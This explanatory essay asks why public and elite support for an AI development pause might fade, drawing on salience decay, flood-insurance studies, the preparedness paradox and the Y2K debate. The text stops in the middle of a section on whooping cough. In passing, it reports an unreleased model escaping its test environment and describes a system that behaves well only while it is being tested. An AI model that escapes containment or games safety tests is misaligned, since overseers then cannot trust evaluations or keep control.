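# Why Support for an AI Pause May Fade: Declining Alarm and Visible Lost Benefits

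## What it means for support for a pause to fade

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt or slowdown in work on the most capable AI models, whether by law, treaty or a company's own decision. Some researchers, company leaders and politicians want one, but it might not last. If a pause began and no catastrophe followed, people might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, while remaining aware of the medicines and economic growth they had given up. Pressure to lift the restrictions would then build.

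The models in question are frontier models, those at or near the most capable level yet built. To make one, a company uses thousands of specialised chips for a single training run. The processing power the run uses is its compute, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for limiting large runs, treats total compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026), but a few chips are enough to run the finished model. Most plans for slowing AI therefore target training, because a huge cluster of chips is much harder to hide than a copied model file.

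Much of the case for slowing down comes from two worries that make each other worse, both described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Misalignment is the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems take over the work of designing their own successors, perhaps faster than people can follow. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cited both when he called for slower progress. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he also says he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Benefits that a pause prevents or delays are called its forgone benefits.

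### What a pause can consist of

The simplest kind of pause is a halt to training. A 2023 open letter asked AI companies to stop training for six months. In 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

A cap on compute is more elaborate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes one that might stay in place for decades. In Barnett's account of such a regime, states ban training runs above a set amount of compute. To make the ban enforceable, they move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would make the cap easier to evade. Each state also lets the others check that it complies. People could keep using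 existing models.

A waiting period is a more limited measure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. A pause can also apply to construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres, which Leicht attacks in *Press Play To Continue* as bad policy and worse politics.

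Not everyone who wants a slowdown would call it a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same passage asks for a slowdown. There are still reasons to use "pause" broadly enough to include slowdowns. Barnett points out that governments need largely the same machinery to slow AI as to stop it. The political risk is similar too, since a slowdown also gives up benefits for the sake of safety, and someone can later decide that the sacrifice was too great. "Full halt" is the clearer term when only a complete stop is meant.

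### How a pause ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes between ending an agreement because it has achieved its purpose and a member wanting to leave before it has. A conditional pause is meant to provide for the first case. It starts or ends when a stated test is met, rather than on a fixed date. The test might be a consensus among experts that methods for controlling advanced AI work. Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole agreement would end. They mostly set rules for states that want to leave early.

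A reversal is the end of a pause by one of three routes, each of which an invented case can show.

- Repeal: a parliament votes to strike out the training cap it passed three years earlier.
- Lapse: a five-year treaty reaches its last day, and its members cannot agree on an extension.
- Exceptions and weak enforcement: the cap stays in the statute book, but the regulator grants a "medical research" exemption to every company that applies.

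Government inaction keeps a pause in place if ending it requires repeal, but ends one that lapses unless renewed. A compute cap is more like the second kind than it looks, because it weakens as developers find ways to get more out of the same compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a training run at the cap would after three years reach a capability that originally took 27 times as much compute (3 × 3 × 3). Limits on research should slow this progress, but probably not stop it. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the cap to prevent capabilities from rising, and each cut would need political support when that support may be fading.

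### The four steps

The claim that support would fade breaks down into four steps:

1. Attention falls, because no new event renews the alarm.
2. People judge the danger to be smaller than they did before.
3. They notice the forgone benefits.
4. Political actors respond, and a reversal follows.

Attention can fall without any change in judgement. Somebody who has not thought about nuclear war for a year may, if asked, call it as dangerous as ever. When people do lower their estimate of the danger, a quiet spell gives them only a thin reason. Finke treats an absence of AI incidents under an agreement as weak evidence for relaxing it, since it is far from clear that development without the limits would be just as safe. (To judge a danger small because the precautions against it worked is the preparedness paradox.)

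Forgone benefits may go unnoticed, since no one can identify the patients whom a drug that was never invented would have saved. But Barnett expects the "most salient costs" of restraint to grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI. He adds that continued access to existing models would soften those costs, and that job losses or misuse of AI could instead increase public support for restraint. Even if the public comes to regret the pause, politicians may be unwilling to end it, because whoever lifts a safety restriction risks being blamed for any harm that follows.

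The whole chain is less likely than any single step in it. If, for illustration, each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from those before it, all four would happen about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). The chance that a pause collapses would be higher, because it could also collapse without all four steps. Once attention has fallen, for example, a company can win an exemption from a regulator whom nobody is watching, even if no one has changed their mind about the danger.

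*Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarises a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would last. Nora Belrose argued that political pressure to lift a pause would grow as countries outside it caught up. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*) feared nearly the opposite, that a pause might last indefinitely. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering.

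### Support, salience and who holds them

Support is the opinion a person gives when asked. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it affects what the person does. Someone may tell a pollster that they favour a pause but never let it affect their vote. Salience decay is the decline in an issue's salience when no new event renews it, and salience can fall a long way before polls show any change in support.

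American opinion in the autumn of 2026 shows the gap between thinking AI is moving too fast and treating it as a top issue. In a late September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the midterm elections five weeks later, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. Besides AI, those issues included healthcare and the Iran war, which ranked with the economy as the leading priorities in a Gallup survey before the vote (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

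The comparison is rough. Thinking AI is developing "too fast" is not the same as wanting to pause it, and AI did feature in the campaign. Data centres played a prominent part in major races, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But even a voter who cares a great deal about AI needs a reason to prefer one candidate on the issue. In Labow's figures, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

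Whether support or salience has fallen affects how easily public pressure for a pause could return. If support is still high but salience is low, a government can lift a pause with little political backlash, but a single frightening incident could make the issue important to that majority again. If support itself has fallen, an incident would also have to change people's minds.

Whether support fades also depends on why people support a pause. Leicht describes the American coalition against fast AI as a mixture of people worried about jobs, the environment, concentrated power and catastrophe. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and he pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Ten years without a catastrophe would not reassure him. So the second step, in which people come to think the danger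 is smaller because nothing happened, applies only to public support that rests on fear of a disaster.

Support among elites, such as officials, legislators, company leaders, investors and prominent experts, can change separately from the public's, and elites can also differ among themselves. In October 2026 most American adults thought AI was moving too fast and leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Elites also have more direct stakes. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, because their leaders rose by believing in the technology's benefits and stand to gain enormously from it. Some of those leaders now ask for limits, which complicates his prediction but doesn't refute it, since asking for limits before they take effect is easier than living under them for five years.

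### Other reasons a pause might end

A pause could end for at least four reasons other than fading concern, and an observer looking back could easily confuse them.

A competitor may break out, which in Finke's example means that a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build. He would let members withdraw at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the same problem in June 2026, arguing that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify one another. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, is a partial parallel. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States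 in 2002, citing a threat from outside the treaty, future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states.

Support for a pause may fade because research gives people good reason to think the danger is smaller than it seemed. A pause that ends for this reason has served its purpose, even if the law never included a test for ending it.

Support for a pause may fade because the government changes. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and then gave notice again, each time after a change of president, though climate science had not reversed.

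Enforcement may also fail while the rules stay formally in place. Members of the Paris agreement were due to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but by September only 57 of 194 had done so, according to Finke's count.

Each explanation predicts a different trail of evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Support faded | News coverage and voters' interest decline well before the decision; estimates of danger drop with no new research behind them; campaigners for lifting point to the quiet record and the lost benefits | Concern is still high, and still moving votes, on the eve of the reversal |
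| A competitor broke out | A datable event outside the pause, such as a new model or data centre, comes shortly before; officials talk of falling behind; the public may be as worried as ever | The rival's position has barely changed in years |
| Research shrank the danger | Advocates of lifting cite specific results; experts who once backed the pause change their minds before the public does | Those experts still object |
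| The government changed | The reversal comes soon after a new leader takes office; opinion on AI is flat across the change | The previous government was already loosening the rules |
| Enforcement failed | Violations, smuggled chips or secret training runs come to light; penalties are rare; repeal comes late or never | Compliance holds until the day of repeal |

Most real cases will fit more than one row. Timing helps to sort them more than stated reasons do, because an official who wants to lift a pause has a motive to cite a foreign rival but not to admit that voters have lost interest. Rivals nearly always exist, so an explanation that relies on one has to show why it became decisive in a particular year. An election can be the way faded support ends a pause, or it can be decided by something unrelated, such as petrol prices, and end the pause incidentally. Whether candidates campaigned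 on AI would help to tell which happened. When enforcement fails, the cause depends on whether inspectors lacked the means or the political backing. The failure is due to fading concern if legislators cut the inspectors' budget after three quiet years, but to technology if new training methods let developers get around the cap.

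## How concern fades when nothing happens

People seldom work out the chance of a disaster from records. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Someone who wonders how common divorce is in their town may think of divorces among their friends. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

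In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. In a variant, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

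Tversky and Kahneman point out that seeing an overturned car makes an accident seem more likely for a while, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war can do the same for nuclear war. If people judge the danger of AI by how easily frightening examples come to mind, a long spell without such examples during a pause will lower their estimate, even if they never consider what the lack of incidents implies.

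### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that most important domestic issues in the United States go through five stages, as the public becomes alarmed about a problem and then loses interest. In the "pre-problem" stage, conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarms the public, but people are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.

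In the third stage, people learn how much money and sacrifice a solution would require. Sacrifice is needed because many problems come from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars, for example, cause smog and congestion, but Americans keep buying them for the mobility. In the fourth stage, interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By this time the public is usually becoming alarmed about another issue. In the final, "post-problem" stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but most of the agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm survive. Downs's example is the Office of Economic Opportunity, created as part of the War on Poverty, which was still running after public concern about poverty had faded.

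In this cycle, public attention can fade without the problem getting any better. Downs argues that people notice what a solution would require them to give up before their attention falls, and that this is part of why it falls. If he is right, the lost benefits of a pause could help cause concern to fade, and supporters could not count on a long period of high alarm before those losses began to matter.

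Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. They tend to hurt a minority much more than everyone else, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to have no exciting quality, or to have lost it. AI development benefits a powerful minority. Whether it hurts mainly a minority depends on the harm in question. Job losses would reach some people long before others, while a catastrophe, which has not yet happened, could hit everybody. AI is exciting for now, and new models and predictions of doom both make good news stories. A pause would cut off the supply of new models and might make the subject duller.

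The cycle is hard to test because Downs let the stages vary in length. According to an essay in the Claremont Review of Books, Downs expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues. The essayist thought the public was only just reaching the late stages more than thirty years after Downs wrote. If the cycle can take three decades, it is little help in predicting how long concern about AI would last.

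### What homeowners do after a flood

Flood insurance purchases in the United States give a much more exact measure of concern, because they show what people will pay for and not only what they say. The federal government sets the premiums, and a flood barely changes them, so if homeowners buy insurance after a flood and later drop it, a change in price is probably not the reason.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined national flood insurance records from 1990 to 2007 with data on 643 floods that the president declared disasters. He compared each flooded community's policies per person with its level in the year before the flood, controlling for lasting differences between communities and for trends in each state. Because the year a flood hits a given place is close to random, he treated the change as an effect of the flood.

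Coverage rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its old level a year later, so a town that had 100 policies before the flood would have 109. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. When another flood hit the same community, coverage rose and fell in the same way.

Homeowners did this even though they could consult decades of flood records and detailed maps. Buyers seem to know roughly what the maps show, because similar houses sell for different prices inside and outside the mapped floodplain, as Gallagher notes from an earlier study of house prices. Someone who took the whole record into account would barely react to one more flood. To find out what kind of learner would react as strongly as these homeowners did, Gallagher simulated one who gives less weight to older years. This homeowner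 estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

E[p] = (S′ + α) / (t′ + α + β)

where S′ = Σ yₛ × δ^(t−s) and t′ = Σ δ^(t−s), and both sums run over every year s from the first to the present year, t.

Here p is the true yearly chance of a flood, and E[p] is the homeowner's estimate of it. The term yₛ is 1 if there was a flood in year s and 0 if there was not. The symbol δ is the share of its weight that an observation keeps each year. If δ is 0.8, last year counts 0.8 as much as this year, and the year before that counts 0.64 as much. If δ is 1, every year counts in full. S′ is the number of floods and t′ the number of years, both counted with these weights. The symbols α and β represent what the homeowner believed before seeing any record. The starting estimate is α / (α + β), and the larger α and β are, the more evidence it takes to change it.

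Estimates of flood risk depend heavily on δ. Suppose α is 1, β is 9, and a town has had five floods in fifty years, none in the last twenty. A homeowner with δ = 1 estimates the yearly chance of a flood at 10 per cent, and a new flood raises that to 11.5 per cent. A homeowner with δ = 0.8 gives the old floods almost no weight and starts at about 7 per cent. A new flood roughly doubles that estimate, to about 13 per cent, and nine dry years bring it back below 8 per cent.

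Gallagher's data look like the forgetful homeowner's behavior. With δ at 1, the model generally predicted a smaller jump in insurance and a slower decline than actually occurred. In every version that fitted acceptably, the best value of δ was below 1.

Still, forgetting is only one possible explanation. Newcomers may know nothing about floods that happened before they arrived. Gallagher tried a model in which 5.5 per cent of the population arrives each year and residents know only about floods from their own years in the county. Many versions of it matched the pattern without any discounting of past floods. His evidence for this explanation is mixed. Coverage fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties with high migration did not differ clearly from the rest.

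Concern could also fade as new people enter politics, even if nobody forgets anything. Ten years into a pause, many legislators, officials and voters would have no personal memory of the events that led to it.

### How soon people cancel

Many people drop their flood insurance within a few years, which community totals don't show. In *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) tracked individual policies. Of 841,000 that began in 2001, 73 per cent were still in force after one year, 49 per cent after two and 20 per cent after eight. For policies that began between 2001 and 2006, the median life was two to four years. Some policies ended because their holders moved, but the median American household stayed in one home for five to six years, longer than the median policy lasted. Owners in high-risk areas kept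 their policies no longer than owners elsewhere.

These figures are shorter than Gallagher's nine years because they track individual policies, while his tracks a community's coverage, which can stay above normal as new buyers replace some of those who cancel. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), which covers 153 Georgia counties from 1978 to 2010, reports that recent floods also raised purchases there, but that the effect faded quickly. In a talk reported by Carrier Management (2013), Kunreuther said that many owners cancel after paying for several years without making a claim.

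Hurricane Katrina, the costliest insured catastrophe of the preceding decades, led many more people to buy policies after it struck in 2005, but they kept them no longer than other customers did. The number of policies in force grew by 14.3 per cent the next year, when growth of 4 per cent would normally have been high. After three years, 48 per cent of the policies from 2006 remained, compared with 53 per cent of those from 2005 and 55 per cent of those from 2004.

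Reminders may have done more to keep people insured. Policies that began between 2003 and 2006 lasted longer than those from the two years before, and Michel-Kerjan and colleagues think a government advertising campaign that started in 2004 was the likely cause. Homeowners who made a small claim in their first year also kept their insurance longer than those who made none. Those with very large claims dropped it sooner, perhaps because many had to move away. A modest loss that shows people how insurance helps may keep them alert better than a ruinous one.

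### Learning the odds by experience

For most policyholders, each year without a flood is slight evidence that they are wasting their money. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, examined how people respond to such evidence. The researchers offered 100 students in Israel a series of gambles for small sums. In one, the student chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points (0.1 × 32).

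Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and no odds, and could press each button as often as they liked to see what it produced before making one choice that counted. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss over the gamble, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

Only 25 students in each group faced any one gamble, so the shares are rough estimates. But in all six gambles, the students who learned from experience chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

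Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons about fifteen times in all, or about seven times per button. Nearly half the time, an outcome with a 10 per cent chance fails to appear in seven presses (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Across the six gambles, 78 per cent of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss Fox and Hadar's suggestion that unlucky samples explain the whole gap, but argue that people underweight rare events even beyond this error. Telling people the true odds could correct the mistake if they have simply not seen enough, but it might not if they give rare events too little weight even when their sample is fair. On either view, a few years under a pause would be a very small sample from which to learn about a rare catastrophe.

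### How fast attention falls

Insurance coverage takes years to drift back to normal, while curiosity disappears in days. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, counted daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, aviation accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of notable people. They followed each article for 300 days and described the decline with a curve made of two parts:

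S(t) = C₁e^(−at) + C₂t^(−b)

S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of the views at the peak. The first part represents people with a passing interest, and the second represents people whose interest lasts. C₁ and C₂ set the size of the two groups. The typical value of a was about 0.4, so passing interest shrinks by about a third every day. The typical value of b was about 0.3, so lasting interest halves between day 10 and day 100, and would not halve again until day 1,000 if the curve held that long. In all five categories, lasting interest became the larger part after ten or eleven days.

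An earlier model, which Igarashi and colleagues tested against their own, works on a scale of years and adds two exponential curves:

S(t) = C₁e^(−at) + C₂e^(−bt)

Its developers fitted the curve to citations of scientific papers and patents, and to online attention to songs, films and biographies. This kind of curve is based on the idea that people keep a memory alive in two ways. Conversation sustains what scholars call communicative memory, which fades quickly, while texts, monuments and ceremonies sustain cultural memory, which fades slowly. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) applies the same distinction to the deaths of 2,362 people. On average, communicative memory fell below the level of cultural memory after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

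No single formula fits best in every case. In the Wikipedia data, the competing formulas fitted almost equally well, and a different one did slightly better for mass murders and for the deaths of notable people. The general shape, a steep fall followed by a long tail, has better support than any of the formulas.

People can look up a plane crash without worrying about flying, and none of these curves tracks opinion about a policy. Still, if attention to an AI scare fell in the same way, most of the loss would come in the first few weeks, sooner than most legislatures could pass a law. By the time a pause became law, the steepest decline would be over, and support for the pause would depend on the slower decline that followed. Anniversaries could help a little, since Wikipedia views tended to rise again about a year after the event.

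### Whether new worries push out old ones

Concern about AI might also fade because people start worrying about something else. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so a new fear makes them worry less about old ones. Downs similarly wrote that a fresh issue has a "more powerful claim upon public attention" than a familiar one.

Gallagher found some evidence that major events crowd out other news. Local television stations seem to have run fewer stories about a flood when it happened in the same month as an important national event. According to the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of Downs's article, the economy is a constant concern in Gallup's surveys of the country's most important problem, while concern about everything else rises and falls.

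But a news bulletin has a fixed length, and a question about the single most important problem forces people to leave out the others, so both measures would show crowding out even if nobody worried any less. In the autumn of 2026, unease about the pace of AI was widespread among Americans even though other issues dominated the midterm elections. This is evidence against the hypothesis but does not refute it, because worry about AI might have been even higher in a calmer year.

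A faded issue can also regain attention through a newer one, since Downs noted that parts of it may become attached to the problem that replaced it. In a recession, fear of unemployment could bring AI back into the news as a threat to jobs, though a government desperate for growth might find a pause harder to defend.

On this evidence, new crises compete with AI for attention, and it is much less clear that they reduce worry about it.

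### Whether the pattern fits AI

Floods recur, and people who have been through one remember it. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the public has no memory of one that could fade. The idea of a catastrophe might still fade, but the flood studies do not measure how long such an idea lasts.

Tversky and Kahneman discuss events that seem so unusual that past experience is no guide. People judge the likelihood of such an event by how easily they can imagine a plausible story that leads to it from the present. If they cannot think of one, they dismiss the event as impossible or very unlikely. According to a 1962 study by Kates that Tversky and Kahneman quote, people on floodplains are "very much prisoners of their experience" and fail to imagine floods larger than those they have seen. It is harder still to imagine how software could cause a disaster, so concern about AI could be weak from the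 start.

The same discussion contains a reason to expect some people's concern to last. People who have settled on a compelling story find it difficult to see the situation any other way. Someone with a detailed picture of how an AI system might escape human control could keep it for years without any event to renew it. Concern can also last when it rests on an argument rather than on a recent event such as a flood. Someone who worries because developers cannot yet check what goals a system has will have the same reason to worry after five quiet years, unless researchers solve the problem. This probably describes researchers and campaigners better than it describes most voters.

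The gambling experiments also suggest that concern could be steadier while people rely on warnings. The students who read the odds gave the rare loss more weight than those who learned the odds by sampling, and most people know about catastrophic AI risk only from descriptions. But people also have direct experience of AI. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents, who read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a certain vaccine, with doctors, who know the same figure but have also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. A person who uses a chatbot every day is in something like the doctor's position. Under most plans for a pause, they could keep using it and would have hundreds more harmless experiences each year. People may find those experiences reassuring, even though they are very weak evidence of what a more capable model would do.

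Perhaps the closest parallel to AI is the homeowners Gallagher studied in communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with places that did not. Local stations in those markets ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations in markets without one. Insurance coverage in the communities that escaped rose about a third as much as in the flooded ones, and the effect lasted six years instead of nine. Within a television market, the increase did not depend on distance from the flood. It also did not clearly depend on whether the flooded area had a history of floods similar to the viewer's own, which a careful learner would want to know.

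So people can become afraid of something they have only seen on television, though less strongly and for less time than the victims. Almost all concern about an AI catastrophe is similarly second-hand. If it behaves like these viewers' concern, it will rise after any incident that gets heavy coverage, regardless of how much the incident reveals about catastrophic risk, and decline when the coverage stops. It might decline faster than theirs did, because they saw flooded houses, whereas a report about a dangerous model may have nothing to show except an expert talking.

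The time between warnings may also matter. Writing later for a general audience, Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods spread over decades with a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. Residents seemed to take all the evidence into account for the cancer cases, unlike for the floods. Several AI incidents within a year or two might therefore add up in people's minds more than the same number spread over twenty years.

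The model escape that led OpenAI to halt training in 2026 was a modest scare of the kind that might keep people alert, as a small insurance claim might. Such escapes should become rarer if nobody is training frontier models. That is partly the purpose of a pause, but it would also remove some of the events that remind people why they wanted one.

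## Why a successful pause can make the danger look exaggerated

People can forget a danger without reasoning about it. But someone who follows AI closely could also lose their fear of it during a pause because of the preparedness paradox. If the pause works, it prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed, and they could mistake the absence of harm for evidence that the danger was small.

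The mistake is easy to make because a record without accidents usually is evidence of safety. An engineer can reasonably trust a bridge more after heavy lorries have crossed it for five years without cracking it. But if the council banned lorries during those years, the engineer has learned almost nothing about how well it would bear them.

### Five quiet years

Suppose an observer has two possibilities in mind and gives each a 50 per cent chance. Either unpaused AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe every year, or it carries none. Governments impose a pause, and five years pass without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the new estimate that AI is dangerous:

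P(dangerous | quiet) = (0.5 × q) / (0.5 × q + 0.5 × 1)

Here q is the chance of five quiet years if AI is dangerous, and 1 is the chance if it is harmless. The formula reduces to q / (q + 1) because the two possibilities started out equally likely. To find q, the observer has to estimate how much risk remained during the pause.

| What the observer assumes about the pause | Yearly risk during the pause, if AI is dangerous | q | Estimate after five quiet years |
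|---|---|---|---|
| It removed the risk | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| It reduced the risk | 2% | 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 | 47% |
| It made no difference | 10% | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 37% |

If the pause cut the risk to 2 per cent a year, the estimated probability that the danger is real should be about 47 per cent. An observer who attributes the quiet years entirely to the pause is wrong by less than three points, while one who ignores the pause is wrong by about ten. The second observer's error grows with time. After twenty quiet years, the estimate should be 40 per cent, but that observer's would be 11 per cent. They would then put the risk in the first year after the pause ends at 1.1 per cent, when it should be 4 per cent.

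People who disagree about the quiet years may disagree about how well the pause worked. Someone who thinks that companies secretly carried on just as dangerously as before is right to drop to 37 per cent. That drop is a mistake only for someone who believes the pause worked. Anyone who blames a pause for delaying new medicines presumably does believe that, since a pause could delay them only if it restricted AI development. They can complain about the lost medicines, but they can't also treat the quiet years as a test of unrestricted AI.

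### Rose's prevention paradox

In this example, the pause probably prevented nothing, even assuming it would have stopped any catastrophe during those five years. There is a 50 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and if it is, five years without a pause would have brought a catastrophe 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.59). The chance that the pause averted one is therefore about 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.41). A critic who says "it probably made no difference" may be right, but that doesn't mean the danger was imaginary or the pause was a bad decision.

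In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described something similar, which he called the "prevention paradox": a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Using American data on heart disease, he estimated that if men lowered their cholesterol by a tenth through diet, about one in fifty would avoid a heart attack by the age of 55. The other forty-nine would change their diets for decades, perhaps without benefiting.

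In Rose's example, a man who thinks the diet will probably do nothing for him is correct, and he may still believe that heart disease is a serious threat. In the preparedness paradox, by contrast, people see that little harm occurred and wrongly conclude that the threat was small. They need to hear what the precaution did. Someone in the position of Rose's dieter already knows that, and needs a reason to make a sacrifice that will probably not benefit him.

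### When quiet is real evidence

Years without a catastrophe are more informative about the danger if comparable AI systems are running without restrictions somewhere else. Suppose a country outside the pause develops and uses frontier models freely for five years without a catastrophe, and that one would have been impossible to hide. If AI is dangerous, that country faced the full 10 per cent risk each year, so an observer anywhere should lower their probability that AI is dangerous to 37 per cent. A country two years behind the frontier, however, provides evidence about weaker models, as do people inside the pause who keep using existing chatbots.

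Safety tests can also provide evidence, and much faster. Suppose researchers develop a test that harmless systems always pass and dangerous ones pass a quarter of the time. A single pass would lower the observer's estimated probability of danger in the example from 50 per cent to 20 per cent (0.25 / 1.25). If the pause had cut the risk to 2 per cent a year, almost seventy quiet years would be needed to justify the same change.

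Real tests may be less informative. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes some weak tests in a model of when to launch a very advanced AI system. The developers in the model start by treating seven levels of catastrophic risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the true risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five.

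Such tests are good at catching terrible systems but much worse at distinguishing between smaller risks. A system with a 10 per cent chance of failing a test is 90 times as likely to pass as one with a 99 per cent chance of failing, but only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with a 20 per cent chance. Even over six tests, if those chances stayed fixed, the safer system would be only about twice as likely as the 20 per cent one to pass them all. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would be even harder to judge.

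Bostrom concludes that developers should decide when to launch as test results come in rather than fix a date in advance, launching sooner if systems keep passing and later if they keep failing. This is the reasoning behind a conditional pause. It also lets officials who argue for keeping or lifting a pause cite test results, which are a better reason than the date.

Human extinction poses a further problem. A blog post, *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), imagines two civilisations threatened by asteroids. One pays for detection and deflection, and the other does nothing. While no asteroid hits, both judge their policy a success. If one hits the unprepared civilisation, nobody there survives to call the policy a failure, so everyone still alive to assess neglect has only seen it succeed. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should discount their own survival as evidence. The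 ordinary calculation still works for disasters that leave plenty of witnesses.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so programmers feared that on 1 January 2000 the programs would read the year as 1900. Banks, utilities and governments spent years finding and correcting the faulty code. Common estimates of the worldwide cost ran from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Only scattered failures occurred when the date came, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was ever coming.

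Sceptics of the Y2K repair effort can point to a rough comparison group. Italy and Russia did far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, as did many small American businesses, and they did not suffer noticeably more. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was wasted or misdirected, and that organisations could often have waited for systems to fail and then fixed them.

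Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses were poor comparisons. They relied less on computers, and much of their software came from large suppliers that had already corrected it for all their customers. Those that started late could also use tools and advice from those that started early. A country that did not join an AI pause could look safe for similar reasons, because its models were weaker or it was using safety methods developed by countries that had paused.

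Some of the faults that slipped through were serious. In the last days of 1999, thousands of card terminals in British shops stopped working because they could not handle dates in the new year. In 2000, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because its software got their ages wrong. These cases show that the fault was real, but not how much damage it would have done if nobody had prepared.

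Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch individual programs fail, yet people still disputed whether the Year 2000 repairs had been necessary. There is no equivalent demonstration of an AI catastrophe, so a dispute over whether a pause had been necessary would probably be harder to settle. Doubts about a pause could also arise while it was still in force and lead to its reversal, whereas the Year 2000 repairs were finished by the time people began to doubt them.

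### Whooping cough in Britain

Vaccination is a precaution that people have to keep taking after the disease becomes rare. Before Britain began routine whooping cough vaccination in the 1950s, doctors reported more than 100,000 cases in a typical year. According to the government's immunisation handbook, they reported about 2,000 in 1972, when around 80 per cent of children were getting the vaccine.

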